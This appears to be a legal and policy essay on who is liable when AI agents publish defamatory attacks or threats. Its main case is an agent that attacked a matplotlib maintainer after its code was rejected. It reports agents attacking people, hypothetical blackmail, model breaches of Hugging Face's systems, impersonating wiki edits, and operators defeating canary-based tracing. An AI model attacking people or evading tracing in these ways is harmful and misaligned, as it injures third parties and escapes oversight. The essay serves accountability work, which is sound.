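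The argument fails if somebody intended the threat. English courts treat a person who uses an unwitting human to commit a crime as the perpetrator. In an old case that Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. Software is an even clearer example of an unwitting instrument, so neither an operator who orders blackmail nor a stranger who plants the instruction can escape liability by pointing out that a model wrote the email.

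Krook looks at four parties in each of five scenarios and finds no liability in nine of the 20 combinations. This count makes the liability gap look larger than it is, because five of the combinations concern the agent itself, which no court could convict, and a case needs only one guilty party.

### Does recklessness close the gap?

An operator who knew that an agent might threaten people, and ran it anyway, seems to deserve some punishment. Lawyers differ widely on how much the operator must have known. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Lab after AI models attacked another company's platform, says a defendant would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as "substantially certain the crime would occur". Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, a law journal comment on AI liability, requires only that the person thought of the possibility and ignored it.

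The combative agent in the earlier example has about a 10% chance of attacking someone across 100 rejections. An operator who knows this is clearly aware of the risk, but an attack is far from substantially certain. Criminal courts often use a standard between mere awareness of a risk and substantial certainty, under which a person is reckless if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustified risk.

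Even Pearson's loose definition doesn't help with blackmail, because that offence requires intention, not just awareness of a risk. Recklessness is enough for some other offences. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to punish a threat of violence if the sender consciously disregarded the risk that it would seem threatening. In England, a person can commit the offence of sending threatening messages recklessly, but it covers threats of death or serious harm, not threats to reveal a secret. In a typical case under either rule, the defendant knew they were sending a message, unlike an operator who was asleep when the agent sent it.

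Krook also writes that when a user plans one crime and a different one results, the user can be guilty of the second if they foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, in *R v Jogee*. Foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to help with a crime, so an operator wouldn't be guilty merely because they foresaw a threat.

The operator's conduct after the threat may be easier to prosecute. An operator who finds the email to the customer, keeps quiet and waits for the money may well have the intent they lacked when the agent sent it.

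To close the remaining gap, Krook proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for users who take commonly known risks. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for dangers to society. Strict criminal liability for users seems too harsh for a single threatening email. It could punish an operator who had taken every sensible precaution, and a civil claim could compensate the victim without a conviction.

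### Who publishes a post that nobody reviewed?

Defamation is usually a civil matter, so the victim sues for damages. In the United States, the victim generally has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them, and was at fault. Insults and opinions don't count unless they imply false facts. Much of the attack on Shambaugh, such as the remark about his "little fiefdom", is therefore probably lawful, but the invented details presented as fact might not be.

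Publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one other person, deliberately or negligently. An operator who gives an agent a blog, tells it to post often and never reads the posts could negligently publish one without knowing it exists.

Leaving a defamatory post online can also count as publishing it. Under the American Law Institute's standard summary of tort law, a person is liable for continued publication if they know that defamatory material is displayed on property they control and unreasonably choose to leave it there. Courts developed this rule for things like graffiti on a wall, and some may not extend it to websites, but it fits an operator who reads an attack on their agent's blog and doesn't take it down.

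The platform is in a stronger legal position than the operator or developer. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided, so GitHub could probably rely on it for a blog it hosts. An operator would find this harder, because the material has to come from another person or organisation, and an agent is neither. A developer would also find it harder, because the law doesn't protect anyone who helped to create the material, and the developer's model produced the words. Courts haven't clearly settled either point.

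The fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the post can't have doubted it, so failing to read it is a good defence against a public figure but a poor one against a private individual. Lawyers could dispute whether the maintainer of a widely used software library is a public figure on matters concerning that library.

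| Claim or charge | State of mind required | If nobody ordered the message |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (England) | A view to gain, or intent to cause loss, in money or property | Probably no offender |
| Extortion by threat (US federal law) | Intent to extort something of value | Probably no offender |
| Threat of violence (US) | At least recklessness about how the threat would seem | Possible if the operator knew the risk, but untested |
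| Defamation of a private person (US) | Usually at least negligence | A careless operator can be liable |
| Defamation of a public figure (US) | Knowledge or serious doubt that the claim was false | An operator who never read it is rarely liable |

English defamation law is tougher on publishers because the victim doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless. The victim must still show serious harm to their reputation.

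Where negligence matters, under a well-known test it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. That is, *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is its size. Suppose that reading a post costs the operator $5 worth of time, and that a defamatory attack does $20,000 of damage. If an agent with a combative file attacks after one rejection in 1,000, reading what it writes after each rejection prevents $20 of harm on average, so skipping the $5 check is careless. If an agent with the default file attacks after one in 10,000, reading prevents only $2 of harm, and the operator can reasonably skip it. In this invented example, the same lack of supervision is negligent with the combative file but not with the default one.

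This kind of formula should weigh the harm against the burden of taking the missing precaution. Krook warns that developers might instead weigh it against all the benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer. But a review step for posts about named people wouldn't delay such a cure.

### What courts have decided so far

Most lawsuits over false statements by AI concern chatbots, not agents that publish attacks. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had proved neither fault nor damage. A victim of a public post could have a stronger case, since strangers read the post without such a warning and some believe it, as happened with the attack on Shambaugh.

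Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements that its AI tools made about him. Google tried and failed to end the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so the suit can continue, but Starbuck still has to prove his claims. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a "sensational" theory in the suit, in which Google's own chatbot supposedly supplied evidence that the company acted with actual malice. Courts should be wary of such evidence, because a model can generate false claims about its maker as easily as about anyone else. MJ Rathbun's account, for instance, named itself as the party that had deployed the agent.

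A German court in Munich held that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, are Google's own content (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal. If the ruling stands, a company that runs a model and displays its answers will find it hard to deny responsibility for them. It is less clear that this would apply to a developer whose model an operator connects to a blog, because the operator decides where the text appears.

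A Canadian case is closer to an operator's situation. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

Families have also sued developers over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In July 2026, De Vynck reported in *Who takes responsibility for AI?* that none of these cases had gone to trial.

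### AB 316, federal law and the EU

California has prohibited arguments like Air Canada's since January 2026. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers, as *Acting with AI* points out. Victims still have to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, what they could have foreseen and who else was at fault. An operator who can't argue that the agent acted on its own can therefore use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. The law also covers only civil claims, so it doesn't address the lack of an offender in a criminal blackmail case.

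US federal law has no general rules on liability for AI agents. This became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems during testing. Anthropic has also reported breaches by its models, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said his company wouldn't sue for now, but that US law had to change. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

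Many lawyers expect existing law to cover such cases. Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), thinks responsibility will probably stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the systems. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, agrees that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but sees harder questions where delegation turns into loss of control. Legal scholars in The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026) warn that applying existing law could be messy, though they think a company is clearly responsible if, for example, its executives understood the predicted risks.

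Unlike with a typical hostile post, nobody has to divide liability for the breaches between a developer and a separate operator, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers only death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, not harm to reputation. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a maintainer who developed depression after an attack might have a claim, but one who only lost work would not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect some framework authors.

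Victims in the EU therefore depend mainly on national law, as the Munich publishers did, and on data protection law, which allows compensation for distress caused by unlawful use of personal data. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on liability for AI harms under English private law, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. Such statements don't bind courts, but judges may find them persuasive.

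### Yao's four questions

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, proposes a detailed way to divide liability between users and developers. It uses Bratman's planning theory to sort interactions by how the harmful step relates to the human's plan, then applies rules courts already use for people.

| Type of interaction | Example | Closest existing rule | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
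| Tool use, where a human controls each step | Someone edits a letter with AI and decides whether to send it | Ordinary product law | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks warnings |
| Joint planning, where the human sets the goal | An agent seeking a speaking slot at Davos agrees to a 24,000-franc sponsorship | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer that failed to limit the agent; the user too, if they approved the means |
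| Joint planning, where the human follows AI advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | The professional if the system made its uncertainty clear; the developer if it didn't |
| Autonomous drift, where the agent leaves the human's plan | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm | An employee who abandons the job | The developer, without proof of fault |

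"Drift" here means leaving the assigned task, whether or not the agent's files or memory have changed.

Arguments about who is liable for an AI agent's conduct rely mostly on comparisons with employees and contractors. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit on the job. That liability ends when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a frolic, but not when the employee makes only a minor detour. Someone who hires an independent contractor sets the result but not the method, and usually isn't liable for how the contractor does the work.

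To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts put four questions to the interaction log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affects a third party?

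If the agent used an unauthorised means to pursue the human's goal, the contractor rules apply. If it replaced that goal with a new one, it was on a frolic of its own. How risky a step was doesn't decide which category applies, but the agent should have asked for confirmation before taking a high-risk one.

In the matplotlib case, the operator's account suggests that the answers to the first, third and fourth questions are yes, since the operator set the coding task, allowed blogging and didn't review the post. The second question is harder to answer. The post may have been a way to get the code merged, as Shambaugh read it, or the agent may have taken up a new aim, as the lesson "Fight back" in its second post suggests. The log might have shown which it was, but it is probably lost.

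Yao divides the incident into stages. Delegating the work was joint planning, turning criticism into a personal attack moved towards drift, and publishing the attack without review brought the case back to joint planning. In Yao's view, the operator's share of the liability depends on how freely they chose to let the agent act and whether they disregarded signs of trouble. The developer or deployer may be mainly liable if the system allowed such posts without specific permissions or a review step. Yao offers a method for deciding the case but does not decide it, and leaves open whether "the developer" is the party that trained the model or the one that wrote the software that could post without review.

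Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Agents would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain they are, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Judges could check for these features without assessing a model's reasoning. If a log is missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled it. In the matplotlib case, a missing log would count against the operator more than any developer.

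### The operator who looks away

The contractor rule could reward operators for refusing to supervise their agents. Suppose two operators' agents publish the same false accusation. The first operator read every draft and corrected the tone but missed the false claim. The second told the agent, "you respond, dont ask me". The first controlled how the agent worked and so resembles an employer, who is liable. The second set only the goal and so resembles a contractor's client, who usually isn't liable. If the attack counts as a frolic, the second operator is even better protected, because the operator's liability then "detaches completely".

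Yao's partial answer is that a user's decision to knowingly switch an agent to an autonomous mode becomes part of the record and can increase the user's share of the fault. Even then, permission to send replies doesn't include permission to invent defamatory claims. This is sensible, but it uses ordinary negligence to undo a result of the contractor rule.

Operators don't really resemble a contractor's client. When courts distinguish employees from contractors, they generally consider whether whoever hired the worker had the right to control the work, not only whether they used it. An operator keeps that right over an agent even if they never use it. Also, when a contractor's client is protected from liability, the victim can still sue the contractor for damages, but an agent has no money of its own to pay them.

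The frolic comparison is also weak for MJ Rathbun. An employee on a frolic pursues private business, such as driving the company van to a friend's party. MJ Rathbun wrote about its assigned work on the blog its operator had told it to keep, which looks more like doing the job badly than leaving it.

An employer's liability usually depends on a wrong by the employee, and software can't commit a legal wrong, so courts or legislators would have to extend the rule to hold an operator liable as an agent's employer. For now, a victim's best claim is probably that the operator was personally negligent. A court would compare the operator's supervision with what a careful person would have done, and ignoring what the agent did would count against the operator.

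### Negligence, product liability or a dangerous animal?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing tort law, including negligence, needs refinement rather than replacement. Courts already handle uncertain causes, for example in medical cases where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, adds that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is less useful for a hostile post, because the fault could lie in the model, the operator's personality file or text planted by a stranger. Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share.

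Pearson would protect ordinary users from negligence claims, on the grounds that even developers don't fully understand their models. A victim would have to prove that the user was reckless, unless the user had technical expertise, had seen the same model do similar harm, or had chosen a tool clearly designed to be dangerous. When the user is protected, liability for careless use would pass to the company that developed or marketed the model. MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran an agent in a virtual machine and switched between several providers, might well count as an expert and lose the protection.

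Pearson suggests that developers could avoid this burden by giving every new user a compulsory tutorial, since trained users would lose their protection. But users could easily click through the tutorial, and a victim would then have to sue someone who had learned almost nothing from it.

Developers object that they can't foresee every use. David Sacks, a former White House adviser quoted by De Vynck, said that a developer isn't "in a position to know exactly how their product is being used". He compared AI companies to Microsoft, which isn't liable when a money launderer uses Excel. This is a good defence when a person orders an attack, but a much weaker one when an agent attacks without being told to, because Excel doesn't launder money unless a person uses it to do so.

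Developers can be negligent without foreseeing the exact message or victim. Lior has argued that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, though Yao replies that this only helps to establish a duty of care and doesn't show how to divide the fault. Calo, speaking about the 2026 breaches, says that proving an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same is true of personal attacks since February.

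Product liability would let victims base their claims on the product rather than the developer's conduct. Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law & AI told De Vynck that it is a possible route under existing law. He also wants new laws to place ultimate liability on AI designers, because they understand the risks best and would then have a strong reason to reduce them. Pearson calls product liability perhaps the best option available now, but rejects it because defects in opaque AI systems are hard to identify and strict liability could slow innovation.

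Product liability in the United States, as in the EU, mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property. A lost reputation alone generally doesn't qualify, which is a more basic obstacle to claims over false accusations. This is a problem for Yao's proposal to hold developers strictly liable for drift, at least when the harm is a defamatory post.

Another option is to treat agents like dangerous animals. The owner of a wild animal is traditionally liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. Under the "one-bite rule", a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Krook suggests a law modelled on the UK's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's keeper. The user would be strictly liable for an agent known to be dangerous, such as one without safeguards. Hilyard Nichols, whose proposal Pearson discusses, would apply the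 one-bite rule to developers instead.

It is unclear what would count as one agent's first bite. If each new installation gets its own, an operator can delete an agent after an attack and start again with a clean record. If one attack puts everyone on notice, the attack on Shambaugh might have used up the free bite for every OpenClaw agent, including those with mild personalities and strict approvals. A sensible rule would be based on what agents with a similar model, configuration and permissions had done before.

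The US Constitution also limits strict liability for false statements. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states can't impose liability for defamation without fault, at least when a publisher or broadcaster makes the statement. A law that made keepers pay for every false accusation might therefore be invalid, unless courts decide that an agent's output isn't protected speech. In an early ruling in a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge declined to hold that chatbot output is speech.

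Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard also compare agents to animals, but they want different rules for different kinds. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* describes their four categories, which depend on how dangerous an agent is and whether it has a clear owner. A harmless agent with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one is a pit bull. Without an owner, a harmless agent is a fox and a dangerous one is a wolf. Victims have someone to sue only if the agent has an owner.

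Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code, which is evidently the matplotlib case. But that agent had an operator, who eventually switched it off. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, similarly presents the July 2026 breach as a version of the wolf scenario, although the agents belonged to OpenAI. Both cases were closer to dogs that had slipped the leash. An anonymous owner can be just as hard to sue as a missing one, but strict liability wouldn't help, because the victim would still have to identify the owner.

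## How can a hostile message be traced to an accountable person?

Investigators can often trace a hostile message through the accounts the agent used, if a platform or model vendor kept records and hands them over. Those records can show whose agent sent the message, but may not show whether that person ordered it. Most proposals for making agents traceable deal only with who owns the agent.

Before anyone had claimed MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. Anyone could have pretended to be the operator, so he asked for proof in the form of a unique key, sent to him and then posted from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone in control of the account could do. Someone who controls an account may not have ordered everything posted there, so he also asked for the history of the agent's SOUL.md. The operator eventually released the file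 without a history.

A displayed name is much weaker evidence of who sent a message than control of the account. When OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, some of their edits appeared under a name almost identical to a real administrator's, according to a report that Techdirt quotes. Anyone who relied on the name would have blamed the administrator, who had nothing to do with the edits.

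### Following the accounts

GitHub's terms of service require a human to create each account, provide a valid email address, and take responsibility for anything that happens under the account. Under GitHub's marketplace terms, an account's owner is also responsible for what automated tools do through it. People may run one free machine account alongside their personal one, according to a copy of the terms kept by ConductAtlas. These rules make an account's owner responsible for what an agent does through it, but they don't give a victim a way to identify that person, and a working email address doesn't prove anyone's name.

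Shambaugh told Actuarial Review that he would next have to subpoena GitHub for the email address, then Google for any information linked to it, after which "maybe you track them down". He worries that a process that takes years can't keep up with attacks by agents.

*Who Owns This Agent?*, by Ruben Chocron and colleagues, similarly argues that ordinary investigation is good enough for a single incident, but that each incident needs its own records, permissions and experts, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

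The evidence is also split between parties who may not know about each other. The victim sees the message, the account name and the time, but not which company's model wrote the message. The vendor that hosts the model has the prompts, the outputs and the customer's account, but doesn't see the harm the output caused. In July 2026, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack on its systems while OpenAI was separately investigating odd activity in one of its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

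### Tracing an agent through its vendor

Chocron and colleagues propose getting the agent itself to carry a marker, which they call a canary, from the victim's side to the vendor's. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would act for the victim. The method has four steps:

1. The authority puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. MJ Rathbun checked its GitHub mentions on a schedule, so a reply containing an invented reference code might have worked. If nobody can message the agent, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave the marker there.
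2. The authority notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority doesn't see anyone's unrelated sessions.
4. The vendor ranks the matches and looks up the accounts. It can then warn or suspend a customer, preserve the records, or give the result to the authority for an investigation or legal process.

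Exact codes worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to interfere. The vendor's search found every code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it, because an agent's software may summarise a page or strip parts of it before the model reads it. Codes in visible text and file names generally reached the model more often than codes in hidden parts of a page.

When an operator might interfere, Chocron and colleagues replace the code with a combination of ordinary properties, such as a certain tone together with a certain topic. Each property is common, but the authority picks the combination at random and keeps it secret. The vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of the chosen properties. The table shows the main results for five properties when nobody interferes.

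| Material the agent read | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter setting cut the false matches for web pages to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material to analyze. The conversations were synthetic, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a vendor's real traffic.

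Even a 1.5% false-match rate produces many false matches in a large log. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window and one belonged to the agent, the search would probably find that one along with about 150 others, so any given match would have less than a 1% chance of being right. The authority could repeat the test with a new combination. If the errors were independent, only about two wrong conversations would match both times, and the right one would have a 93% chance of doing so. But the errors may not be independent, since a long, varied conversation could match again for the same reason. A property search can therefore shorten a list of suspects, but it shouldn't be used to name anyone. A random code doesn't have this problem because it is very unlikely to turn up by coincidence.

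An operator who knows about the method and tries to defeat it can make it much less effective. In one test with such an operator, detection fell from 96.4% to 19.2% for conversations, but only from 96.9% to 93.9% for web pages. Trying to defeat the method can also make the agent worse at its task. In related runs, a hacking agent's success rate fell by more than half.

The burden on vendors and operators seems manageable. Finding exact codes takes time proportional to the number of sessions searched, which the time window limits. A property search takes more work because the vendor has to run a classifier over every active session and briefly store the data it needs. Ordinary operators wouldn't have to register or reveal who they are.

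If the attack was published, the vendor might be able to run a simpler search by looking in its log for a sentence from the post, since the log contains what the model wrote as well as what it read. A session that produced the sentence before anyone had published it would be very strong evidence. This search would still work after the operator had shut down the agent. Chocron and colleagues tested only markers in what agents read, so this method still needs testing.

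### What the session shows about orders

Once the vendor has found the session, its prompts may also show whether a person ordered the attack. A prompt from the operator such as "write something angry about this guy" would show that the operator ordered it.

A vendor's log is much less useful for ruling out an order than for proving one, because the operator may have given the order in an earlier session or through another vendor's model. The vendor may also be unable to tell which instructions a person typed, since OpenClaw's heartbeat is sent as a user message and the flag that marks it as a heartbeat stays in the operator's software.

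### Where the trail ends

Vendors can't trace a message when the operator runs a downloaded model on their own machine, because no vendor has a log. Shambaugh stressed this problem in his first post. Agents like the one that attacked him use a mix of commercial and open models, and the free software that runs them is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so no company can switch them all off.

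Tracing is also harder when an operator uses several vendors. Srinivasan (2026) argues that liability rules assume a single agent with a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, but current tools let people combine agents from different providers. She wants policymakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise. In the matplotlib case, an authority would have had to ask each of the operator's providers.

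Vendors keep logs for a limited time and may delete them before a victim discovers a post, which might not happen until a job application goes wrong months later. If someone used a stolen API key, the logs lead to the key's owner instead of the person who used it.

### Identifiers, labels and registers

The table compares tracing with the other main proposals.

| Measure | Does it show whose agent it was? | Does it show whether that person directed the message? | Use so far |
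|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-side tracing | Yes, down to a vendor account | Sometimes, if the vendor opens the session | Research tests |
| Agent identifier | Yes, if a registry ties it to a person | No | Proposals and early standards |
| Label on an automated account | No, only that software posts there | No | Reddit and X |
| Registration | Yes, if it covers the operator | No | Moltbook has a human confirm each agent; a US Senate bill covers agent providers |
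| Tamper-evident log | Not by itself | Often | Proposals |
| Disclosure of prompts after an incident | Not by itself | Often | Case by case |
| Human approval of claims about named people | Only if the record identifies the approver | Yes, for messages that went through it | Optional in OpenClaw |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed a unique identifier that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed identifying individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, and described this as most worthwhile where a system makes payments or contacts real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that investigators could use identifiers to respond to incidents and to act against the particular agents causing harm.

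It is unclear what an identifier should be attached to. *How to Count AIs* says the first question to answer after a harm is "Which AI Did It?", and that this is hard because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents built from the same release share a version tag and a fingerprint of the model's weights, so these identify only a group. Even identifying the group would have been useful in the matplotlib case, because Shambaugh would have known which developer to ask.

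When an agent publishes a hostile post, the agent's identifier should lead to its operator. Shambaugh told Actuarial Review that changing an agent's core personality makes it a completely different entity. If he is right, an identifier for the agent alone could become invalid every time someone edits its personality in SOUL.md, but the operator would still be the same person.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system built on this idea. An operator registers an agent with a third-party registry and gets a pseudonymous identifier. Like a license plate, the identifier tells the public little, but the registry can trace it to a legally responsible person. The registry can also hold a profile of the agent, including the models it uses and what its operator has authorised it to do. A website could ignore the identifier, check only that one exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A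 neutral party would hold the sensitive data and release it through due process of law if the agent caused harm.

The authorisation entry comes closest to recording what the operator wanted, but it describes general permissions. An entry such as "may publish blog posts" would have been accurate for MJ Rathbun whether or not anyone ordered the attack.

Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin registering agents under existing standards, without new legislation. But a person planning harassment has no reason to register. License plates work because police can see when a car doesn't have one, whereas an unregistered agent can look like a human user. Registration would therefore work best on sites built for agents, or for actions that already require everyone to show identification, such as opening a bank account.

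Legislation could put more pressure on operators. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no registration regime specifically for AI. She would penalise sellers who don't register advanced models and commercial buyers who don't check that the models are registered. A similar rule for agents could make platforms check that agents are registered.

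Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is narrower. It would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could act for users on large platforms (DLA Piper, 2026). A federal standards agency would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way to establish human ownership of agents on social media. The bill may not reach someone who runs OpenClaw at home, because it mainly covers services that consumers choose to represent them.

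Labels already in use show that an account is automated, but they don't identify the person responsible for it. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that on 31 March Reddit began putting an [App] label on the profiles of automated accounts. Social Media Today reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person". TechSpot compares the labels to the "good bot" tags on X.

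Labelling MJ Rathbun as an AI agent would not have identified its operator. A label can make a victim less afraid that an angry stranger wrote the post, but a person may still have ordered the attack through a properly labelled account.

Shambaugh's policy proposals also concern ownership. He wants rules on identifying AI, operator liability and tracing agents to their owners, and a duty on platforms to enforce them. In part two of his series, he argues that hiring, journalism and law all depend on tracing actions to individuals. These proposals fit his view that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack. Anyone who thinks it matters for blame would need to add a rule about logs.

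### Recording who chose the words

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. In a common design, each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator could still rewrite the whole chain, so the software regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party.

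An outside fingerprint of the log would show whether an operator had removed an order from it, but it couldn't restore a deleted log. MJ Rathbun's operator destroyed the whole virtual machine, so a fingerprint would have proved that a log once existed, but only an outside copy would have preserved its contents. The log should also include edits to the personality file, everything the agent read, and whether each message came from a person or a timer. Without those details, investigators might mistake drift or a planted instruction for the operator's choice.

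After an incident, somebody has to see the prompts. An independent examiner could read the relevant parts and report whether a person had ordered or approved the message. In the matplotlib case, these parts would have included the personality file, the scheduled jobs and everything between the refusal and the post. Publishing all the prompts would be a bad rule, because an agent's files may contain its owner's emails, health details and information about other people.

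Requiring human approval would often prevent this uncertainty. The software could hold any post that makes a claim about a named person until the operator approves it, and record the approval. An approved attack would then be on record as directed output. If an attack went out with no recorded approval, either the check failed or someone switched it off. matplotlib already applies a similar idea to new code.

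Software that holds messages for approval will miss some attacks, such as those that describe a person without naming them, and will hold back harmless posts that thank a contributor. People who approve messages all day stop reading them. An operator who controls the software can also remove the approval step. The step would make more sense as a default setting than as a requirement of criminal law, with courts treating its removal as evidence of carelessness. Operators who left the default in place would still be protected against many attacks that nobody ordered.

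### Anonymity, surveillance and mistaken blame

Some people have good reasons to publish anonymously. Someone who uses an agent to write about corruption in their town could lose their job if a registry leaked their name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target agents and their users. Hadfield and colleagues answer that registries should collect little data and release names only through due process. That is reasonable where courts are independent and the registry is secure, but Moltbook's exposed database shows that young companies can be careless with such records.

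Victims often don't need the operator's name. A platform or registry could forward a complaint to the operator, who could correct the post and stop the agent while remaining anonymous. A victim needs the name mainly to sue or to support a prosecution. American courts often require plaintiffs to show that their case has some substance before the court will unmask an anonymous speaker, and registries could follow the same rule. Shambaugh might not have passed that test. He called the post defamatory in February but told Actuarial Review in March that he didn't think it was libelous, because the untrue parts weren't seriously damaging.

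Vendor-side tracing raises a more serious privacy problem. A marker identifies everyone whose AI reads it, so a government could put one in a banned article and ask vendors which customers had used a chatbot to summarise it. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, limit their number and keep records for audit. These safeguards don't help much if the authorised party abuses the system. Vendors could also require a court order, refuse markers on pages meant for the public, and tell customers about a search once secrecy is no longer necessary. A code in a direct reply to one agent is far less intrusive than a classifier that examines the tone and topics of thousands of conversations.

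Innocent people could also be blamed for an attack. Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, so if an authority had left a marker in the public GitHub thread, his own sessions might have matched. A match shows only that a model read the marker, so the vendor should also check whether the session produced the agent's posts. Even if it did, the account holder's key might have been stolen.

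Chocron and colleagues want vendors to review matches before acting on them and to set stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more harm. A weak match can justify preserving a session's records for a few weeks, because this does little harm to an innocent customer. Suspending an account requires more evidence, and giving someone's name to an angry victim requires more still. Before accusing a customer of ordering the attack, an investigator should find the order or the approval in the log.
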